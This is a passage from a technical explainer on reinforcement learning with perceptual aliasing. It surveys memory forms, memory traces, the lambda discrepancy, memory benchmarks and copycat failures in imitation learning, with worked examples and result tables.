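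Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues report that eFeX is exponentially faster than naive exploration on several difficult graphs with aliasing. A simple chain of 20 places shows how such a large gap can arise. At each place, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that acts at random needs about 2.1 million moves on average to get through, while one that recognizes each place and remembers what it has tried needs at most 230. Aliasing makes it harder for eFeX to track what it has tried, because its counts depend on its own map. If the agent confuses two places on that map, it may think it has explored both when it has explored only one.

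### Looking again

An agent can tell two look-alike situations apart without memory if it can find a view that shows the difference. Whitehead and Ballard built their block-stacking program around this idea. Before each move, the program shifts its attention four times, which gives it up to five views of the same pile. It isn't told which views are ambiguous, so it has to learn which ones to rely on.

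Their Lion algorithm trusts the view that promises the most, which takes the "lion's share" of the credit or blame. Whitehead and Ballard describe the following cycle:

1. The agent collects its views of the current situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimated value in any of them.
2. The view that gives this action its highest value becomes the lion.
3. After acting, the agent compares the lion's estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.
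4. If the lion's estimate was too high, the agent resets it to zero. Otherwise it corrects the estimate in the usual way.
5. The agent adjusts the estimates for the other views by a smaller amount, in proportion to the lion's error.

Suppose the corridor agent can also look at the floor, which is red at s2, blue at s5 and grey everywhere else. At s2, its estimate for moving right is 3000 when it looks at the wall and sees X, and 1500 when it looks at the red floor. X has the higher estimate, so it is the lion. The agent moves right to s3, which is worth 2560, so the move was worth 0.8 × 2560 = 2048. The estimate for X was too high, so the agent resets it to zero. On the agent's next visit to s2, the red floor is the lion, and its estimate rises towards 2048.

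The value an agent learns for an ambiguous view is an average over good and bad situations, so it will eventually prove too high in one of the bad ones. In a world without randomness, a clear view avoids this problem as long as the agent also has a clear view at every later step on the way to the goal. This is why the program learns tasks from the end backwards. It also learns where to look, because it values each shift of attention by the value of the view that follows, and ambiguous views now have low values.

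In the test, the program had 30 moves to pick up the one green block in a random pile of four, with up to three others on top of it. At first it failed in almost every trial. After 1000 trials it failed in fewer than 5 percent, and it needed about 25 percent more moves than the best possible policy. Piles with the green block at the bottom remained the hardest, and the program failed in about 10 percent of them. In those piles, the lion's value estimate was still too high about 45 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when nothing covered the green block. Some of these errors came from random exploration and from stopping after four shifts of attention. One reset can also make the estimates for earlier situations too high, so the errors spread backwards.

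Whitehead and Ballard had first tried lowering the value of views whose results varied, a method that Grefenstette had used successfully in a different task. It worked poorly with the blocks. A very ambiguous view can seem reliable if the agent has mostly met one of the situations that produce it, and even an accurate penalty may be too small to make the agent prefer an unambiguous view.

The Lion algorithm's harsher rule is a drawback in worlds with any randomness. If a stack of blocks falls over by accident, the agent may reset a good view, and the chain of resets that follows can destroy a good policy. Whitehead and Ballard suggested ignoring small or occasional overestimates but had not tested this.

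The algorithm also assumes that every situation has at least one available view that distinguishes it from the others. This assumption fails when, for example, a bus driver needs to know whether the stop bell rang earlier and can't tell by looking around the bus. McCallum describes this limit differently, saying that the agent needs a path to the goal made up entirely of unaliased states. The two versions agree if the agent has only one view of each place. With several views, the agent can pass through a place that looks ambiguous from one angle, as long as another angle makes it clear.

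### Robots that learn to search

A single view is rarely enough for a real robot to tell two situations apart, and looking again can mean moving a camera past several shelves. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms to look around in this way using asymmetric advantage weighted regression (AAWR). The robot starts from recorded demonstrations, which are often flawed, and learns to imitate the better actions more strongly. Each action gets a weight of exp(A/β), where A is its advantage, or how much better it is than the robot's usual behaviour in that situation, and β is a setting. With β at 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1.

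The method is "asymmetric" because the networks that estimate the advantage have information that the policy never receives. When the robot searches for a toy with its wrist camera, these networks also get the toy's position in the image from an object detector, so they can give credit for a turn that brings the toy into view. After training, the policy runs without these networks. Hu and colleagues prove that estimates based only on the information the policy receives don't, in general, lead to the right solution.

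Copying an informed teacher is not enough. In a simulated task, Hu and colleagues first trained an expert that knew where the object was, then trained a robot that had only a wrist camera to imitate it. The expert went straight to the object without looking around, so the robot never learned to search. It headed for the middle of the workspace and succeeded about 80 percent of the time, failing when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view. A policy trained with AAWR learned to scan the workspace and succeeded every time.

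On a real robot, they used the learned search to help π0, a general-purpose robot policy that has no memory. The search policy, which uses past observations, moves the camera until it finds the target, and then π0 grasps it. The table gives the percentage of successful grasps and the average number of steps. The fixed route is a hand-written program that visits every hiding place in turn.

| Task | AAWR | Same method without extra sensors | Fixed route | π0 alone |
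|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, first object | 44%, 37 steps | 0%, 34 steps | 44%, 105 steps | 17%, 263 steps |
| Bookshelf, second object | 44%, 27 steps | 17%, 30 steps | 22%, 107 steps | 33%, 230 steps |
| Bookshelf and cabinet | 40%, 46 steps | 10%, 38 steps | 45%, 183 steps | 10%, 280 steps |
| Additional shelf on the floor | 50%, 43 steps | 40%, 67 steps | 30%, 297 steps | 20%, 253 steps |

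AAWR's clearest advantage over the fixed route is speed. The fixed route grasped the object slightly more often in one of the four tasks, and in two it scored higher on a separate measure of how well the robot found the target and kept it in view. No method succeeded in more than half of its attempts, although these figures include π0's grasping mistakes.

The extra sensors probably do more than resolve ambiguity. In another simulated task, the object was always in plain view, and AAWR still did better than the version without extra sensors. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network given the object's position doesn't have to learn to find it in the image. This may also explain some of the gains in the search tasks.

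### How people learn when situations look alike

People also have trouble learning when a display hides differences between situations, but removing some of the ambiguity doesn't always help. In *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning in a Dynamic Decision Making Task*, Zaval and Gureckis (2010) asked students to choose between two robots that produced oxygen on Mars. On any given trial, one robot yielded 10 points more than the other. But each choice of the lower-yielding robot added about 8 points to every reward over the next nine trials, or 70 points in all. (The paper's formulas give the higher reward to the wrong robot, but its description and graph make the design clear.) Always choosing the robot with the higher immediate reward yielded 40 points per trial, and always choosing the other yielded 100.

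The hidden state was the number of times, from 0 to 9, that the student had chosen the lower-paying robot in the last nine trials. One group saw ten lights, one for each number. Another saw five lights that each stood for two numbers, a third saw two lights that each stood for five, and a fourth saw none. Each group had about 45 students, and every student made 500 choices.

The students with ten lights made the better long-term choice significantly more often than those with two or five. The students with no lights had the most ambiguous display, but they did not do significantly worse than those with ten (p = 0.06). Earlier studies of similar tasks had found an advantage for a full set of lights. Only the group with five lights did no better than chance. A misleading display may therefore be worse than none. Zaval and Gureckis suggest that the lights limit the strategies people consider.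 Students with two lights, for example, spent unusually long in the middle of the range, as they would if they kept switching between robots.

The five lights formed a circle, and the active light went round it twice as the hidden number rose from 0 to 9. The same light therefore stood for both 0 and 5, whose payoffs differed by 39 points. In a second experiment, Zaval and Gureckis compared this display with one in which the light went round once, so that each light stood for two neighbouring numbers whose payoffs differed by only 8 points. Each light still stood for two numbers, but the ambiguity was much smaller when measured by the difference in payoff.

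On average, students made the long-term choice about equally often, 52 percent of the time with the double circle and 54 percent with the single one. However, the students with the double circle fell into two groups. Some stayed a long time at the point where the light started its second round, apparently because they didn't want it to return to positions they associated with low payoffs. With only 21 and 19 students in the two conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the averages.

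Zaval and Gureckis assigned the displays at random, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the lights. But they recorded only choices, which don't show whether a student had learned to treat one light as two situations. Even the ten lights didn't show which choice was about to drop out of the last nine. The next number depends on that choice, and a student could know it only by remembering it.

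## How do neural networks learn what to remember?

McCallum's trees and the clone-structured graphs store memory in a form that people can inspect, with a separate internal state for each history or place that matters. A neural network's memory is usually a list of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. The designer chooses the form of the memory, and training determines how the network uses it.

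The delivery robot has to remember what it read on a sign until it reaches a junction 200 steps later. Whether a network learns to do that depends on the form of its memory and on how training corrects its mistakes.

### Five forms of memory

The simplest memory is a stack of recent frames, which the network receives together as one observation. Four frames are usually enough for a program that plays Atari games, because they show which way things are moving. A robot that has to remember a sign it saw before entering a long hallway would need a stack that still includes the sign, and nearly all of the frames would show the same hallway.

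A recurrent network updates a hidden vector with each new observation, and the vector stays the same size however long the run is. Training has to find an update rule that writes the sign's message into the vector and keeps it there for 200 steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a popular type of recurrent network, has gates that control how much of the old contents survives each update.

A transformer keeps a long window of observations and uses attention to calculate, at each step, how much weight to give each one. At the junction, it can give almost all the weight to the sign. But training on a window of 1500 steps requires calculating weights for over a million pairs of steps, and doubling the window roughly quadruples that number.

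The robot could also keep a running average of its observations, with older ones counting for less and less. Or it could learn when to write to an external store, such as a few bits that it can set and clear.

| Form of memory | What it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stack of frames | The last k observations, exactly | The input grows with k, and older observations are lost |
| Recurrent hidden vector | Whatever training has taught the network to keep | Training must pass error signals back through every step |
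| Attention over a window | Every observation in the window | Computation grows with the square of the window, and older observations are lost |
| Fading average | A blend of all past observations | Old cues become faint |
| External store | Only what the agent writes | The agent has more actions to learn |

### How the error signal reaches the cue

Suppose the robot has a recurrent network and turns the wrong way at the junction. If the hidden vector no longer contains the sign's message, slightly changing how the network responds at the junction won't help. Training needs to change how the network processes the sign, which the robot saw 200 steps earlier.

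Backpropagation through time finds this correction by tracing the error back through every update of the hidden vector. At each step, it multiplies the error signal by a factor that reflects how strongly the new vector depends on the old one. With a factor of 0.9, less than a billionth of the signal is left after 200 steps. With a factor of 1.1, the signal grows about 190 million times and ruins the update. A factor of 0.99 leaves 13 percent, which is enough to learn from. The gates of an LSTM make it easier to keep the factor this close to 1.

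Training programs often save computation by tracing errors back only a fixed number of steps. If the limit is 50 steps and the sign appeared earlier than that, the network can't learn from an error at the junction to store the message. Attention links the junction directly to the sign, so the error doesn't have to pass through every step in between, but the sign must still be in the context window.

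### Remembering and assigning credit

After a long delay, an agent may forget the cue, or it may fail to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward. These are separate problems, and the second is called credit assignment. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, measure it by the credit assignment length, which is the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned more total reward than any worse action. This length is 1 if every mistake brings an immediate penalty, and it spans the whole run if the first action makes no difference to the reward until the end.

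Two versions of a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with a goal on one side, were used to test memory and credit assignment (learning which earlier actions led to a reward). In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which side is correct. It gets a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule in the corridor, so it quickly learns to keep moving and only has to remember the cue. In the active version, the agent starts one step to the right of the cue and has to step left to see it. That step helps only at the junction, so the agent has to remember the cue and also link the early step to the much later reward. An agent that can't use the cue has an expected return of at most 0.5, compared with 1 for an agent that can.

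| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | Solved it at memory lengths from 50 to 1500 | Began to fail at 250 |
| Active T-maze | Did better than the LSTM at around 100, but failed at 250 | Failed at 250 |
| Simulated robots with hidden positions or speeds | Learned more slowly in most tasks | Learned faster in most tasks |

Ni and colleagues conclude that transformers improve long-term memory but not long-term credit assignment. The transformer succeeded in the passive maze, so it could remember the cue long enough, and it also reached the junction in the active maze. Extra layers helped when the credit assignment length was about 100 but not when it was much longer.

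Moving the cue also changes how often the agent sees it. In the passive maze the agent sees the cue on every run, but in the active maze only when it looks. At first, looking does not help because the network has not learned to use the cue, and it can learn this only from runs in which the agent happened to look. Part of the difficulty may therefore be that the agent has to learn to look for the cue and to use it at the same time.

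Success in the passive T-maze did not carry over fully to an image-based task in which the agent saw a colour, spent a long time collecting apples and then had to go to the square of the same colour. With delays of more than 120 steps, transformers did slightly better than LSTMs, but both found the right square only about a third of the time, as an agent without memory can. Most of the reward came from the apples, so remembering the colour added little to the total. At a delay of 1000 steps, about 30 percent of the LSTM runs broke down because their error signals were no longer valid numbers.

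The transformers in these 2023 tests had at most four layers, so the results don't show how larger models would do. Still, the slower learning on the simulated robots, where the tasks need a memory of only a few steps, suggests that a network that can look back 1500 steps may need more experience to learn that it only has to look back two.

An agent can sometimes use its own actions to reduce how far back it needs to remember. Ni and colleagues list a game called Repeat First, in which the agent has to keep repeating the first thing it saw. A run can last 831 steps, but the policy needs a memory length of only 2, because the agent can copy its last answer.

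### Writing to memory by action

In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave an agent memory bits and extra actions that set or clear them. The agent sees the bits as part of its next observation, so it can follow a memoryless policy and still remember. They compared this to leaving a book by the door so that you will take it to work.

With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for this enlarged problem is also the best for the original one. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* contrasts this result with the older view that memoryless policies are inadequate for POMDPs.

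In one example, a cart fetches a load from one end of a track and delivers it to the other. The cart can't sense whether it is loaded, so between the two ends it can't determine which way to go. It can solve this with one bit of memory, which it sets at the unloading end and clears at the loading end. Whenever the bit is set, the cart drives towards the loading end.

Designers can add more bits in two ways. They can give each bit its own memory action, which adds one action per bit, but the agent then uses a step each time it changes a bit. Or they can make every ordinary action also specify the new contents of the memory, which takes no extra time but doubles the number of actions with each bit. An agent with four ordinary actions and five bits has nine actions in the first design and 128 in the second.

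When writing to memory is an ordinary action, the agent can learn it from rewards without passing an error signal back through a network. But this makes credit assignment harder, because setting a bit has no value until the agent has learned to act on it.

Peshkin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by adding a second loading place, where the cart picks up the wrong load and receives a penalty at the end. Even an agent with a good policy sometimes goes there while exploring. SARSA(λ) with λ at 1 then penalizes every choice in the run equally, including the good ones. Another algorithm, VAPS (value and policy search), makes larger corrections to choices that were unlikely under the current policy, so it mostly penalizes the exploratory mistake. Over 50 runs of 1000 trials, VAPS consistently came close to the best policy and SARSA did not. The two did about equally well when there was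 only one loading place.

These problems were small and used one bit of memory. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note that binary memory had performed poorly in practice. They report that other kinds of external memory did better than both binary memory and LSTMs on well-known partially observable tasks.

### Memory that fades

A fading average requires neither memory actions nor training of the memory itself. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, call it a memory trace and update it at each step by the rule

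z_t = λz_{t−1} + (1 − λ)y_t.

Here y_t is the new observation, written as a list with a 1 for what the agent observed and a 0 for everything else. The forgetting factor λ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a higher value makes the trace fade more slowly.

In the corridor, suppose λ is 1/2 and the agent starts at s0 and moves right. When it reaches s2, the trace has a weight of 0.5 for X, 0.25 for B and 0.125 for A. At s5, the weights are 0.56 for X, 0.25 for D, 0.125 for C, 0.03 for B and a smaller value for A. The agent can tell the two places apart by the weight for D.

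In theory, the trace can preserve the whole history, since Eberhard and colleagues prove that two different finite histories never produce the same trace if λ is a ratio of whole numbers. However, the difference between two traces may be too small to be useful. Two histories that share their last m observations have traces at most √2λᵐ apart. With λ at 1/2 and m at 20, that limit is about 0.0000013. To choose different actions for the two histories, a network would have to respond very sharply to this difference, and networks learn sharp functions less easily than smooth ones.

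Their main theorems compare a trace with a window of recent observations when the agent has to estimate values. The theorems assume a limit on how sharply the estimate can change with the trace, and the comparison is based on how complex the set of possible estimates must be to reach a given accuracy. When λ is below 1/2, the two forms of memory are equivalent by this measure, up to constant factors. The newest observation then has more weight than all earlier ones together, so we can read it from the trace, remove it, and recover the one before it the same way.

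When λ is 1/2 or more, this decoding can fail because older observations can together match or outweigh the newest. But a larger λ can give a distant cue much more weight. If the cue in a T-maze is k − 1 steps old at the junction, its weight is (1 − λ)λ^(k − 1), which is highest when λ = (k − 1)/k. For k = 100, the best λ is 0.99, which gives the cue a weight of about 0.0037, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ when λ is 1/2.

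Eberhard and colleagues prove that the complexity needed for the T-maze grows at least in proportion to nᵏ with a window and at most in proportion to kⁿ⁻¹ with a trace, where k is the corridor's length and n is the number of different observations. If n is 4, doubling the corridor's length squares nᵏ but only multiplies kⁿ⁻¹ by 8. They also conclude that traces can efficiently solve every task that windows can.

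This result counts every possible window, but only a few of them ever occur in the T-maze, so it does not prove that a window-based learner will need an enormous number of runs. Lower complexity gives a stronger guarantee on error, but an agent with a weaker guarantee may still learn well.

The experiments favour traces. One used a random walk over 1001 positions, with a sensor that reported which of 11 zones the agent was in but gave a random reading half the time. A linear value estimate needs 11 weights with a trace, but 11ᵐ with a window of m observations, which is 161,051 for a window of five. The estimates based on traces had significantly smaller errors.

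Eberhard and colleagues also trained agents in the T-maze with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In long corridors, a pair of traces, one holding only the current observation and the other fading slowly, worked better than a stack of frames. The researchers set both the slow trace's λ and the size of the stack using the corridor's length, which an agent in an unfamiliar world wouldn't know. The main experiments didn't include a recurrent network, so they don't show whether a trace would do better than one.

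### Detecting aliasing from two value estimates

As in the corridor, aliasing can do harm even when the agent can represent a good policy without memory. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, analyses this in a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The learner has a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which uses the estimates to improve the policy. The best policy available to the actor has a control cost only 10.4 percent higher than that of a controller that sees everything, but the learner ends up with a much worse policy.

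The critic causes the error by treating variation from the hidden part of the state as a feature of its value estimates. This leads the actor away from the best policy. The error disappears if the learner looks far enough ahead before bootstrapping. Gözel reports that experiments with deep networks closely matched these predictions, although the exact results apply only to this kind of problem.

Errors from bootstrapping can also help an agent discover that its observations are ambiguous. In the corridor, one-step learning gives X a value of 2688 and full returns give it 3024. If every observation identified the state, the two methods would give the same value. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to detect aliasing and train memory. *Detecting partial observability in decision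 processes and improving value with memory* (Scott, 2022) describes the early work behind the method.

The lambda discrepancy is named after λ, the parameter that controls eligibility traces. To calculate it, the agent estimates the value of each action at each observation using two settings of λ, such as 0 (one-step learning) and 1 (full returns). It then combines the differences between the two sets of estimates into one number, for example their root mean square.

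The estimates differ because one-step learning treats each observation as if it were a state. In the corridor, it calculates values for an imaginary world where moving right from X leads to C or E at random, whatever came before. Full returns come from the real corridor. (The figures 2688 and 3024 count visits to s2 and s5 equally. Allen and colleagues give later visits less weight, which would change the figures to 2048 and 2709.)

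The discrepancy shows that the agent needs memory, but not where the ambiguity is. With equal visits, the two values of X differ by 336, while those of D differ by 1049, even though D occurs in only one place.

Now suppose the agent has one bit of memory that records whether it has passed C. Both methods then give X a value of 2048 before C and 4000 after it, and they agree at every other observation too. An agent can therefore improve its memory by adjusting it to reduce the discrepancy between the two methods, without knowing what the hidden states are.

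Some policies can hide the aliasing. In a T-maze where the goal is worth 1 and the other side is worth 0, an agent that turns up or down with equal probability gets 0.5 on average whatever the cue was. Without discounting, averaging full returns and one-step learning then both give each cue a value of 0.5. If the agent goes up two thirds of the time, the average full return is 2/3 after the "up" cue and 1/3 after the "down" cue. One-step learning still gives both cues a value of 0.5, because it passes the value back through corridor squares that look the same in both cases. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy between the two estimates, almost every policy does.

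Some tasks have zero discrepancy under any policy. This is sometimes the right result, because memory wouldn't help. For example, if a coin toss always decides which of two look-alike rooms the agent enters, the agent's history contains no clue about which room it is in. But in a task called Parity Check, the discrepancy is zero even though memory would help. The agent sees two colours in turn and then reaches a junction, where it should go up if the colours belong to the same family, such as red and pink, and down if they don't.

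Neither colour alone indicates the right answer. If the right choice earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1, the full-return and one-step estimates both give every observation a value of 0. Allen and colleagues found that adding a random one-bit memory almost always revealed a discrepancy between the two. For example, suppose the bit records that the first colour was red, and the agent usually goes up when the bit is set. Full returns after red and then pink are then positive on average. The one-step estimate is still 0, because neither the agent's observation at the junction nor its memory shows whether the second colour was pink.

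Like McCallum's test for differences in future reward, the method gives no signal until the agent has received some reward.

Allen and colleagues used the discrepancy in larger tasks by training a recurrent network with PPO and adding two value estimators that take its hidden vector as input. Training penalized differences between the two estimators while fitting each to the agent's experience. They tested this on a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, Battleship, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a robot uses a noisy sensor to find valuable rocks.

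With the penalty, agents learned faster and finished with significantly better results in all four tasks, averaged over 30 runs. In the larger version of RockSample, the other agents quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. The second value estimator alone didn't explain the gain, because the version that had it without the penalty was never the best when Allen and colleagues compared settings. But on small classic problems, the ordinary recurrent network was already almost optimal, so the penalty could improve little.

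### Testing whether memory helps

A recurrent network can beat a memoryless one for reasons other than memory, which makes many older results hard to interpret. In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone introduced deep recurrent Q-learning and tested it on Atari games with flickering screens. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that the results were mixed when programs saw one frame at a time, with different algorithms improving in different games.

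In 2022, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov argued that ordinary recurrent agents are a strong baseline for many POMDPs. Some of their test tasks hid a simulated robot's speed, which the agent could work out from two successive positions, so good results on those tasks are weak evidence of long memory.

Tao and colleagues found a more surprising problem in similar tasks, where, for two of the simulated robots, a recurrent network that saw only positions did better than a memoryless network that saw the full state. Recovering the missing information can't have given the recurrent network its advantage, since the memoryless network already had that information. Wider networks also did better, and agents generally did better when they trained on more copies of the environment at once, even with the same total number of steps.

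One proposal is to check whether a task is "memory improvable" before using it to test memory. The check compares two agents with roughly the same algorithm and settings, one of which gets more information about the state. If the extra information doesn't help, the task is a poor test of memory.

In Battleship, for example, the basic agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second agent sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, and a third also sees where the ships are. The second agent's performance is a fair target because the grid contains everything a perfect memory could provide, whereas the third agent has information that no memory could recover. This distinction also matters for the check, because if the delivery robot had never passed a sign, telling it the correct turn would improve its results, but giving it memory would not.

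Tao and colleagues used this check to build POBAX, a set of test tasks that includes mazes, Battleship, RockSample, simulated robots and a survival game in which the player's inventory is hidden. They left out tests of pure recall, such as repeating a shuffled deck of cards backwards, because they wanted to cover the kinds of hidden information that agents usually face.

Tao and colleagues then tested three agents, all trained with PPO: a recurrent network, a recurrent network with the lambda discrepancy penalty, and a transformer. All three did better than agents without memory but worse than agents with more information about the state. Each result was an average over 30 runs. They left one maze out of the set because it required memory, gave rare rewards and was hard to explore, which together made it too difficult.

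## Why does an agent with memory still confuse situations?

A delivery robot with plenty of memory can read the sign and still turn the wrong way at the junction. Its network may have stored two different messages in almost the same form, or may still hold the message from an earlier sign. If the robot was trained on recorded demonstrations, it may have learned to follow a misleading pattern in its own history. The robot may also treat its own guesses as evidence about where it is.

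### Merging situations that need the same action

When a network learns only which action to take, little in its training pushes it to distinguish two situations while both call for the same action. El Asri and Trischler (2019), in *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, tested whether failing to distinguish them does harm, using a small maze from McCallum's dissertation. The agent starts at a junction and makes two choices. Going right gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to one dead end, while going left gives −0.7 and leads to another. Turning right is best at both dead ends, but it gives 0.7 at the first and 1 at the second. The best policy is therefore left and then right, for a total of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for going right twice.

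The agent's observation identified each of the three places, so any confusion had to arise inside the network. If the network gives both dead ends the same value v, going right from the junction seems to be worth v − 0.5 and going left v − 0.7, so the agent prefers to go right. Every agent that failed did end up going right twice.

El Asri and Trischler trained recurrent networks, both LSTMs and the simpler GRUs, with a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. Some agents also got a bonus for keeping their choices varied, and some learned to estimate values.

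| Network | Training | Failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Policy gradient alone | 14 |
| LSTM | With the bonus for variety | 6 |
| GRU | Policy gradient alone | 10 |
| GRU | With the bonus for variety | 1 |
| GRU | With value estimates | 0 |
| Two networks without memory | Policy gradient alone | 0 |

The distance between the hidden vectors for the two dead ends quickly fell to zero in a failed run, but grew in a successful run as the agent learned to go left. When El Asri and Trischler changed the rewards so that the first dead end required a left turn, the LSTM never failed and the GRU failed 4 times. In a harder version, each move took two commands. The network failed in 5 of 50 runs when the dead ends needed different commands, in 15 when they shared only the first command, and in 46 when they shared both.

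These comparisons show that sharing an optimal action causes failures, but they don't fully establish how. The agents learned from full returns, which are higher after going left even if the network merges the dead ends. The failures may also occur because learning to turn right at the dead ends makes "right" more likely at the junction, which shares their output layer. Changing the best action at the first dead end would remove this effect too.

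A larger network gave a similar result in a text game. The player needs 11 commands to find a bottle of shampoo and put it in a chest. "Go west" is correct twice. After the first time, the player takes a key and goes back east, and after the second, opens the chest and puts the shampoo in. In the run that El Asri and Trischler plotted, the probability of wrongly going east at the last step rose as the hidden vectors for the two "go west" moments became more alike. With both the bonus and value estimates, 3 of 50 runs failed. Without the value estimates 22 failed, and without the bonus 45 did.

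Value estimates help because a network that has merged the two dead ends can't predict 0.7 at one and 1 at the other. Whitehead and Ballard likewise counted a merger as safe only if the situations had equal values and shared an optimal action. Agents that learned the maze by Q-learning failed in at most 5 of 50 runs, and El Asri and Trischler attribute those failures to too little exploration. They also suggest that merging could explain why dialogue programs repeat themselves, but they ran tests only in the game.

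### Acting on an out-of-date cue

If the delivery robot passes a second sign that contradicts the first, it has to replace the old message, and a network that has learned only to preserve a cue may fail to do so. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues tested this in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors that each begin with a new cue and end in a junction. Only the latest cue matters, and the agent must get through every corridor for a run to succeed.

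The experiments compared several forms of memory, including an LSTM, a transformer called GTrXL, and Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), which stores observations as traces that fade over time. The table gives success rates for corridors of 10 steps and corridors of random length up to 10 steps.

| Corridors | Length | LSTM | FFM | GTrXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 3 | Fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
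| 10 | Fixed | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 1 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 3 | Random | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 10 | Random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

FFM's results show most clearly that keeping a cue and replacing it are different skills. It handled a single corridor of random length perfectly but never got through three. The transformer's results are less informative about replacement, because it did no better than chance even with one cue to remember. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute this to rare rewards, since the same transformer solved a simple memory task with frequent rewards.

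The researchers suggest that the LSTM does well because it learns when to forget. In another comparison, recurrent networks without gates handled only a few of the changes in maze size, GRUs handled more, and LSTMs did best.

A second task, Color-Cubes, requires the agent to update some memories and keep others. The agent must visit three coloured cubes on a 5 by 5 grid in a given order, while cubes that aren't the current target sometimes jump to new places. It sees the colours only at certain moments, so it has to keep track of which cube is where. Every agent had a success rate of zero. None of them saw the colours throughout, so we can't tell whether they failed because of memory or because the task was too hard to learn for other reasons. Comparing them with a better-informed agent, as Tao and colleagues proposed, would help to settle this.

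Shchendrigin and colleagues later built ALER (Adaptive Learnable Experience Rewriting), which adds a set of memory slots to an LSTM. At each step, the network computes new content x and a weight w for each slot, with the weights adding up to 1. A slot with old content m is updated to (1 − w)m + wx, so a weight of 0.99 replaces almost all of the old content in one step, while a weight near 0 leaves it almost unchanged. A separate gate mixes what the agent reads from the slots with the LSTM's hidden vector before the agent acts.

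ALER succeeded in every run in 15 of 16 versions of the Endless T-Maze and had a success rate of 0.82 in the other. After training on ten corridors of 10 steps, it still succeeded every time when the corridors were 30 steps long. The LSTM's success rate fell below 0.5 at 20 steps and to zero at 30. Measurements of the slots support the intended explanation. Before the first write in a new corridor, a simple classifier could read the new cue from the slots with an accuracy of 0.52, about chance. After that one write, its accuracy was 0.99.

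However, an older design called S5, which updates its memory with a learned linear rule, also reached at least 0.80 in all 16 versions. An agent can therefore replace a cue without explicit slots or an LSTM's gates.

ALER and S5 also did about equally well when the agent had to transform a cue instead of replacing it. Both scored at least 0.99 on all five tested combinations of runes, the markers that can change which exit is correct. The LSTM scored between 0.78 and 1.00, and FFM scored between 0.59 and 0.65 on the three combinations that require the most memory states.

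With images as input, ALER did only slightly better than the LSTM. It had the higher average in eight of ten versions, with three training runs for each version, but its overall average was 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the LSTM. On the combinations that require the most memory states, both were often close to the 0.5 that guessing would give.

At junctions with eight or more exits, no design had a success rate above 0.35, and many never succeeded, although guessing among eight exits would be right one time in eight. An agent may do worse than guessing because of how it is rewarded. It receives 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, so a guess among eight is worth −0.75 on average, while letting the time run out gives −0.20. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use the cue therefore does best by never choosing, and then it gets no rewards from which to learn what the cue means.

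### Copying the last action

A robot that learns by imitation faces a different problem, because more history can give it more misleading patterns to copy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can match the recorded braking very well by braking whenever the light is on. But when the network drives the car, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network never starts to brake. A network that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

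Past frames can have the same effect as the light. De Haan and colleagues cite a different Wang and coauthors, who tested two driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's past positions. That network predicted recorded actions better but drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4 for the other.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trace many such failures to policies that repeat the previous action. Suppose a recording shows a car braking at a red light for 100 frames and then accelerating for 100. A policy that copies the previous action is right at 198 of the 199 frames that have a previous action, or 99.5 percent. It is wrong only at the frame where the light turns green. When the policy drives the car, the previous action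 is its own, so once it brakes, it never stops braking, even after the light turns green.

Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots whose speeds were hidden. Two successive frames reveal the speed, but they also reveal much about the last action. In all six tasks, earlier actions predicted the next action better for the imitators than for the demonstrator. One walking robot kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over.

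They train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's features, and train those features to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one, since the two are usually similar. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so the features lose only the information about the previous action that the next one doesn't share. A further penalty discourages the policy from using more information than it needs. The table shows the average total reward.

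| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
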